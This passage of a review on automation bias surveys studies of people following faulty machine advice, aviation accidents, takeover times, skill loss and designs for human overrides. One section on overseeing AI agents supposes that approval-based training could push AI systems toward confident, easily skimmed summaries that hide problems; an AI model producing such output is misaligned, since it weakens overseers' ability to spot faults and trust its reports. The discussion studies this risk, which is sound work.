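Skitka tested the role of effort in a study that left participants with nothing to look up. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing, and they read how reliable each source was. They chose the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they do not look at the other evidence, and much less because they look at it and discount it.

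In two similar studies, about a car and a nuclear plant, either the computer or the gauges indicated a problem that required action, while the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated that action was needed. Wrong instructions in the flight experiments usually called for action too, so some of the students who obeyed may have preferred doing something to doing nothing.

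The heart-sound trial is hard to reconcile with Skitka's conclusion. The doctors who judged first had listened to the recording and committed to an answer, yet they still gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. The difference may come from how clear the evidence was. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it is in the red zone, but a faint heart murmur is harder to be sure of, and an unsure doctor may take the AI's disagreement as a sign of having misheard. If so, more of the errors would come from self-doubt, and fewer from skipped checks, when the evidence is ambiguous.

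Changes in the doctors' confidence support this. As the AI got worse, those who judged first became less sure of their initial answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led the doctors to question themselves instead of the machine, though they call this interpretation tentative.

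The evidence is mixed on whether people accept wrong advice because they have learned to trust the machine. In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid guessed that it reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. They still followed its wrong instructions, so they cannot have done so because they overestimated its overall reliability. But students made fewer errors of both kinds if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable were not clearly more likely to let its labels guide treatment.

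Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for errors of commission and 0.44 for errors of omission. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been excusing their mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to change pilots' sense of responsibility by making some of them accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

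Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omissions or commissions. Adding a second crew member may have diluted responsibility further but also helped catch what the first one missed, so that the two effects cancelled out. In the same study, explaining both kinds of error to students beforehand reduced commissions from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce omissions. This suggests that the errors have partly different causes, since a warning can prompt someone to question an instruction on the screen but does little when no instruction appears.

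People may not accurately report why they followed a machine. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions sometimes remembered confirming signs that had never been there.

### Does expertise protect?

Expertise helped most in the mammography study, where very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many of the AI's wrong ratings as inexperienced ones. They were also much less easily swayed when the AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* notes that the inexperienced group was less confident in its own ratings. Even the most experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms the AI had labelled wrongly.

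Experience made no clear difference in the heart-sound trial, but only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced doctors, and their specialties varied widely. A senior anaesthetist may be no better than a resident at recognising a murmur in a recording. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, doctors behaved much as members of the public had in an earlier version, but the disease and the drug were invented, so medical knowledge could not help them.

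These results fit the idea that expertise protects people from a machine's wrong advice only when it gives them a better answer to the specific question and enough confidence to keep that answer, and a medical degree or a pilot's licence does not guarantee either.

### When following the machine is reasonable

One can argue that these doctors and pilots were behaving sensibly. Checking everything takes time, and a person who follows an aid that is right 94% of the time will usually be right. An experimenter who plants errors can make this good habit look like a bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), writing about computer support in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can give a mistaken idea of why people make these errors, and so lead to remedies that do not work.

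The argument for deferring to the machine is strong when the person's judgment is weaker than the machine's. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, an AI classifies 96% correctly, and their errors are independent. In every 100 recordings, they will disagree on 27 on average, and the AI will be right on 24 of those and the doctor on three. A doctor who knows only these figures should switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree, even though this means abandoning some correct answers.

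An experiment can answer the objection if it gives people good reason to stop following the machine. The heart-sound trial did this by letting the AI deteriorate. The doctor in the example would disagree with an AI that was always wrong on about 75% of recordings. If the AI were as good as advertised, the probability of seven or more disagreements in a block of ten would be only about 1 in 180. A doctor who judged first could have noticed such a run without ever learning the correct answers. But the run might instead mean that the doctor was bad at the task, and a doctor unsure of their own hearing could reasonably suspect that first. The picture that did not match the sound was a clearer sign that the system was faulty.

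The 1999 experiment answers the objection in another way, because participants knew that the gauges were perfectly reliable. Nobody who had read them had a good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted them. A student might still have decided that checking was not worth the trouble, but it took only a glance and was part of the task. The airline pilots failed by their own standard, since they said that nobody should shut down an engine on the message alone.

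Deferring to a machine is harder to defend when people get feedback, but only if they get enough of it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. A doctor could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points in recovery in samples that small, so it was reasonable to still half believe the labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar, but they argue that the doctors should still have judged the drug's effectiveness from the recoveries they saw. Their argument is most convincing for the useless drug, because 70% of untreated patients recovered, so no drug could have raised the recovery rate by more than 30 points.

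None of these designs shows whether people do better with a real system that makes mistakes at its usual rate. To find out, researchers have to count both the errors people avoid by following the system and the correct answers they lose. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* reports both for doctors classifying fatty deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. Junior doctors made 800 classifications with and without DeepSeek-R1, a language model. With its help, 33 classifications (4.1%) went from right to wrong, mostly where the report was ambiguous or the case was on the border between two categories. But their most common error, placing the most advanced type of deposit in a lower category, fell from 88 cases to 21. The junior doctors therefore had good reason to use the model, though borderline cases were where they should have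 doubted it most.

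## Whether the person has the time and skill to take over

A person who notices a fault and judges it correctly still needs the time and skill to act before it causes harm. There may be too little time once the machine starts to fail, and the person's skill may have faded while the machine was doing the work.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the last four and a half minutes from the flight recorders.

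Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot switched itself off. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to take over an aircraft that was unusually hard to fly. It was night, and they were in slight turbulence near the highest altitude at which the aircraft could fly. The same fault had also disabled the software protections that normally keep an Airbus from stalling, or losing lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

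| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 4 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
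| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilots recognised the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, but neither called for the procedure that covers it, and neither mentioned the stall. Even without the autopilot, the A330's controls would have held it practically level, and the copilots needed only to make moderate corrections to stop it rolling. All three speed displays were right again after about a minute, but by then one copilot's inputs had already taken the aircraft beyond the limits of normal flight.

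The BEA attributed the copilot's first pull on the controls largely to surprise, but could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. A message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots had learned to associate the kind of shaking a stall causes with excessive speed as well. The stall warning later became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and came back when he correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, he responded to its return by pulling up again.

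At high altitude, neither copilot had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable speed readings. They had practised stalls in the simulator at low altitude, and they knew each stall was coming.

Other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise did not follow the emergency procedure either, but they stayed close to their flight path. Most crews evidently coped with this handover, so the accident is poor evidence of how often such handovers fail.

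### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France crew had to take over from an automatic function that had stopped, while the crews in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents had to override one that kept acting on false data.

The function, MCAS, was software that Boeing added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it from acting again, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

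On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. The crew countered them until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they cut power to the motor that was moving the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.

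Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and leave it off. The crew judged the fault correctly and cut the power, but this left them without an easy way to correct it. The tail was already pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that the first officer tried to move the tail by hand and said it was not working. About half a minute before the impact, the power was evidently back on, probably because the pilots needed the motor to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

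Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a fault within seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts the assumed time at four seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) puts it at three, citing the Indonesian investigation.

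Boeing had reason to doubt these figures. In 2012 two of its pilots tried a similar fault in a simulator. One recognised it and reacted in about four seconds, with a colleague's help. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked by email whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second finding, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. An international review team also found no studies to support the FAA's own guidance on pilots' reaction times. One slow reaction in a simulator is too little evidence to estimate how many pilots would be slow, but it is enough to rule out four seconds as a safe upper limit.

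Boeing's simulator tests were also easier to handle than the real fault. According to the NTSB, they reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other effects of a bad sensor, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The three real crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. They all responded differently, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

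Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* adds that pilots can now always overpower it with the control column.

### How long drivers need

Researchers have measured takeover times most often for car drivers, usually in a simulator where the automation suddenly asks them to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

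Some drivers take far longer than average to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway when they felt ready, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. Because the drivers were free to wait, some of the long delays may reflect caution rather than inability.

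Drivers can also take the wheel before they are able to control the car well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but made worse decisions, so a fast reaction can be a sign of too little warning.

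A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping generally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. That is enough time for most of the drivers in these studies. By contrast, the Uber car in Tempe warned its safety driver too late for anyone to respond.

### Reactors that do not wait for people

Nuclear engineers allow for slow human responses by designing plants that need no operator action at first. British and German safety analyses assume no helpful action from the control room during roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. American designers have often used shorter periods, such as ten minutes. The AP1000, a newer American reactor, has safety systems designed to work for 72 hours without operator action.

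Under such a rule, nobody has to diagnose an accident in the minutes when alarms are most confusing. The rule protects the plant when operators do too little, but it does not stop them from acting, as when the operator at Three Mile Island cut the flow from the emergency pumps. Designers who don't rely on operators to act early still have to consider what an early mistake could do.

The approach also requires the machine to keep things safe by itself during the waiting period. A reactor can shut down and cool its core automatically, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Even so, an autopilot that held the last safe attitude and thrust for a minute might have given the Air France crew time to understand the fault.

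### When the machine overrides the pilot

Sometimes a person cannot respond in time. A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a tight turn cannot fly the aircraft and may be seconds from a fatal crash. The US Air Force therefore fitted F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, though the pilot can override it.

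Auto GCAS takes control at almost the last moment. A pilot who had noticed the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so one who has not is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The break-even condition applies with the roles reversed, since the pilot's error rate is very high in the few cases where the system acts. A system that took control earlier would override many pilots who were flying low on purpose.

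Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that accidentally flying into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Such crashes killed two F-16 pilots in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was beginning to install Auto GCAS. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two other pilots within four months of its introduction. By 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

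Saves alone do not show how often the system takes control when it shouldn't. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, which is some evidence that the system is reliable. If those tests resembled real flying, the failure rate is probably below 0.2% per pull-up.

Like Auto GCAS, MCAS moved an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, but it could act on a single false reading, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed. It also acted repeatedly, including when the pilots were already responding. Auto GCAS acts briefly, when an alert pilot would want the same manoeuvre, and then returns control to the pilot.

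### Why automation can erode skill

The people most likely to need a skill suddenly may be those who rarely use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation*.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, including taking control when the automation fails. But people keep up a skill by using it and seeing the results, and the automation has taken over the work that gave them this practice. An experienced operator who has only watched the system for years may therefore have lost the skill to control it. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

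Bainbridge expected this problem to grow with time. The first operators of an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their replacements would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

If the argument is right, people's unaided performance will decline after they start using automation. This matters when the organisation's safety plan depends on them taking over, but not when they will never need the skill again.

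### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

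The drop is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might also explain the decline.

The results with AI also complicate the explanation that doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, three percentage points below their rate without it three months earlier. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, a useful AI should have kept detection at least near the old level. The shortfall could be chance, or the patients or the workload could have changed. The study is a good reason to measure skill loss properly, but it is weaker evidence of how large the loss is.

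Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who tended to let their minds wander while the automation flew had more of these problems.

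These results fit the Air France accident, where much of the difficulty was diagnosing the problem. But Casner's pilots had no earlier test results for comparison, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

Practice seems to help pilots handle the aircraft. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did.

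### How a better checker can leave weaker people

Staff can lose skill even if their organisation foresees it. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated checker look for errors together. The checker sometimes fails, and the organisation can pay to keep its staff in practice.

In the model, the squares of the sensitivities add, as they did for two independent detectors that share their full readings:

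d′² = baseline evidence + staff's trained skill + checker's evidence.

The staff wrongly reject 5% of good work. Baseline evidence, such as simple tests that anyone can run, contributes 0.25. The checker contributes the square of its d′, or nothing when it fails.

| Checker's own d′ | Staff's trained skill (in units of d′²) | Errors detected, checker working | When it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
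|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Each row describes an organisation whose checker has worked for a long time. The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice, and its staff detect little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would.

This is because skill adds less when the checker is good. One more unit of skill would help the staff in the last row detect about 10 percentage points more errors with the weakest checker, but only 0.2 points more with the strongest, which leaves so few errors to find. The same unit would add about 16 points during a failure, but failures are less common than normal operation, so the organisation spends less on practice.

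The organisation in this example bears all the consequences of its errors and foresees the loss of skill, so it is not being careless. Averaged over long periods that include failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during failures alone, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

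Whether that is a good trade depends on when errors occur. The averages are accurate only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If a software update disables the checker and introduces new faults, or an attacker waits for the checker to fail, performance while the checker is down matters much more than the averages suggest.

Training that starts after the checker fails may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough skill for every decision until the training takes effect, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times what they need. Rejecting more work is a quicker remedy. If the organisation with the best checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its detection at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

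Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet measured it in a real organisation. The result also assumes that checkers and people can substitute for each other. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example when only an expert can interpret what they find, and improving such a tool could be a reason to train people more.

### Rules that require recent practice

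Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to remain active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an annual test and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. To fly a type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

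Rules that require recent practice help only if the practice covers the skills needed to take over. The more experienced copilot on Air France 447 had last landed an A330 in early March, so he flew the outbound leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. This met the requirement, which did not include flying by hand at high altitude or without speed readings, as he and his colleague had to do four minutes before the crash.

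A regulator may also not know how much practice people get. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was in a poor position to determine how often pilots did so. The reactor rules are stronger in this respect, because they require both a minimum amount of work and a test of what the person can still do.

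### People who oversee AI agents

Few such rules exist for people who supervise AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these supervisors and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who reviews an agent's code gets less practice at writing code and finding faults in it. Someone who uses an agent from the start may never learn enough to review its work.

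They also suggest that poor oversight could make the agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that expose problems. Users would then find it even harder to notice faults, and their approvals would become even less informative.

Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have little direct evidence of the whole process. They rely on studies of other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during an assisted task does not show that someone has lost the ability to do the task alone.

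In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, although people who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The experiment covers one short session with new material, so it supports the concern that beginners learn less with an assistant more than the claim that experts lose skills they already have.

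One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference affects how hard the job is, but it doesn't show whether people get worse at it over time. To test for a decline, researchers would have to measure how well people find faults without AI before they start using agents, then repeat the test on the same people months later.

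Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. How much of this practice an organisation needs depends on what it would do if the agent or its checker failed. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation that can safely delay the decision or suspend the service may need few or no people ready to take over. A software team can often stop releasing changes until its checker is working again, while an airline crew has to keep flying the aircraft.

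## Designs that make overrides more reliable

Having practiced recently keeps people able to act, but most attempts to improve their decisions instead change the evidence they have, the order in which they see it, the cases they receive or the overrides they may make. Under the override inequality, a change helps if it raises the catch rate (*h*) without raising the false-override rate (*f*) too much, lowers *f* without losing many catches, or sends people the cases in which the machine is most often wrong.

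### A second source of evidence

A second instrument or program that does not share the machine's faults can raise *h* by revealing errors that the machine's own display would hide. It can also pick out cases for review. Suppose two programs each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 180 cases, and the first program will be wrong in half of them. A person who reviews only those 180, with an *h* of 60% and an *f* of 5%, leaves about 50 errors across the 1,000 cases. The same person reviewing all 1,000 outputs without the second program would leave 85.

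The gain shrinks if the programs share a fault. If half of each program's errors come from the same bad data, both will be wrong in about 53 cases instead of 10. The person never sees those cases, and the total rises to about 74 errors.

In breast screening, AI can serve as a second source for radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, reported that the radiologists and AI together found 269 cancers in about 55,600 women, compared with 250 for the two radiologists alone. This design required the software and added cases to the consensus meetings.

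### Asking for the person's judgment first

If people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, they have to look at the evidence for themselves. This is meant to raise *h*.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of presenting a simulated AI's advice to 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing it with an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

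In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to having people record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. Radiologists who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make them slower.

Answering first therefore seems to raise both *h* and *f*. It suits people who accept too many outputs, but it could worsen the decisions of people who already reject too many correct ones, as most of the bail judges did. It also does not always raise *h*, since doctors in the heart-sound trial abandoned correct first answers when the AI disagreed.

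### Practising on failures

Someone who has only seen a machine succeed has little reason to check it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and exposed some of them to wrong diagnoses in training. That group later checked more of the evidence before acting on the aid's advice, but still not everything they should have. The training requires little beyond simulator time.

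Organisations can also insert simulated failures into live work. Airport X-ray machines add fake images of weapons to pictures of real bags, a method called *threat image projection*. The machine records whether the screener responds and then reveals that the threat was fake. This makes threats seem less rare and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

The low-prevalence theory predicts that planting threat images among airport X-rays leads screeners to catch more real threats but also to search more bags needlessly. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a screener with the d′ of 3 described earlier would miss about 51% of threats. If planted images raise the share to 5%, the best threshold falls and the screener would miss about 30%. In 10,000 bags with 100 real threats, the screener would catch 21 more threats and make about 53 more needless searches.

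Airports do not usually publish how many real weapons their screeners miss, so the public evidence comes mainly from laboratories. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, reduced misses when targets then became rare. But planted failures only prepare people for faults that resemble them, so a screener who practises on guns and knives may get no better at spotting a new kind of bomb.

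### Confidence scores and explanations

People can use a machine's confidence score to judge how strong their own evidence must be before they override it. If the machine is right in 90% of the cases it marks as 90% certain, overriding it in those cases requires an h/f above 9. In cases it marks as 60% certain, an h/f above 1.5 is enough. The scores help only if they match how often the machine is right.

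Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's predictions of strangers' incomes. Adding the AI's confidence scores led people to rely on it more when it was more certain, as they should, but did not make their final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants knew little that the AI didn't, so they had little basis for correcting a prediction even when a low score gave them reason to doubt it.

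Explanations are meant to show people when the machine's reasoning is bad. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people less likely to override the AI when it was right (lower *f*), but also when it was wrong (lower *h*).

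A wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. The explanation usually comes from the same system as the answer, so it is not independent evidence, and checking it can take as much work as solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) varied how much work checking took in a series of experiments with mazes. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made a hard maze much easier to check, for example by drawing the proposed route. Explanations did not help when checking them was about as hard as solving the maze. By the same logic, an AI agent that asks to run a script would help its user more by listing the files the script will delete than by giving its reasons for running it.

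### Choosing which cases people see

Sending people only some of the cases gives them more time for each one and changes the *e* they face. If the selected cases contain more of the machine's errors, overrides improve reliability more at the same *h* and *f*.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as more independent of their own than it was. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

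Overseers sometimes choose which cases to check. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some participants focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers where they expected the AI to award points wrongly. They preferred this to checking every answer, but the workshops did not measure whether they caught more errors this way.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, offer a formal rule for spreading a fixed budget of human answers over many tasks. For each task, the number of human answers should be proportional to

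√(importance × variance the AI leaves unexplained / cost per answer).

In a survey of 68 questions, the variance the AI left unexplained ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions are equally important and cost the same, the hardest one for the AI should therefore get about three times as many human answers as the easiest. The variances are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as the answers arrive.

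The method matched the accuracy of an even spread with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulated data, but only 4.5% fewer at most in the real survey. It is designed to estimate averages, such as how often an AI is wrong on each type of case, and not to catch individual errors, so it is more useful for auditing a system than for deciding which outputs to stop.

### The Swedish mammography trial

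Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which AI sorted the mammograms and supported the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results after two years of follow-up.

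In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI-supported group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

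The design combined several of the remedies above. Radiologists knew the risk score from the start, which was meant to make them more willing to suspect cancer in high-risk images and less willing in low-risk ones. This is the two-threshold strategy that signal detection theory recommends. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. They had instructions to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

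The table combines the final results with earlier figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
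| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which still met the trial's main goal of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

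Radiologists often overrode the AI. It placed 655 women in the highest-risk group, but radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them despite the instruction, dismissing about 400 flags. Recalling all of them would have increased total recalls by more than a third. Only about 82 women in the whole AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, so by the trial's measure at most 82 of the dismissals were mistakes and at least four in five were right. However, the two-year measure leaves out slow-growing cancers that would have come to light later.

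However, the cancers that people tend to miss are less likely to get a second reader under this sorting. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same AI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of those diagnosed between screenings, so more than half of that second group would have gone to a single reader. The trial's overall results suggest that the other changes more than made up for this. Radiologists with AI found fewer lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, but that difference could be due to chance.

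MASAI is strong evidence that this combination works better than two radiologists without AI. It doesn't show which part helped, or whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group's scans were read by AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD offers a hint, since *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI in that study, used alone, found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (uncertainty range 0.93 to 1.04).

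Most of the radiologists in MASAI were experienced, and the trial used only one type of machine and one AI system. The time saved must also be weighed against the price of the software. The economic analysis was still under way when the results came out, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

### Limits on who may override, and how

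If people's mistakes mostly go in one direction, organisations can try to lower *f* by allowing overrides only in the other. Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, apparently because staff were too optimistic, and small adjustments often reduced accuracy. A company with this pattern could require approval for upward or small adjustments, but it would lose some good ones, such as those from a salesperson who knows about a promotion missing from the computer's data.

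Making overrides harder can also block the ones that people need. In a trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), American hospitals tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors heeded 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

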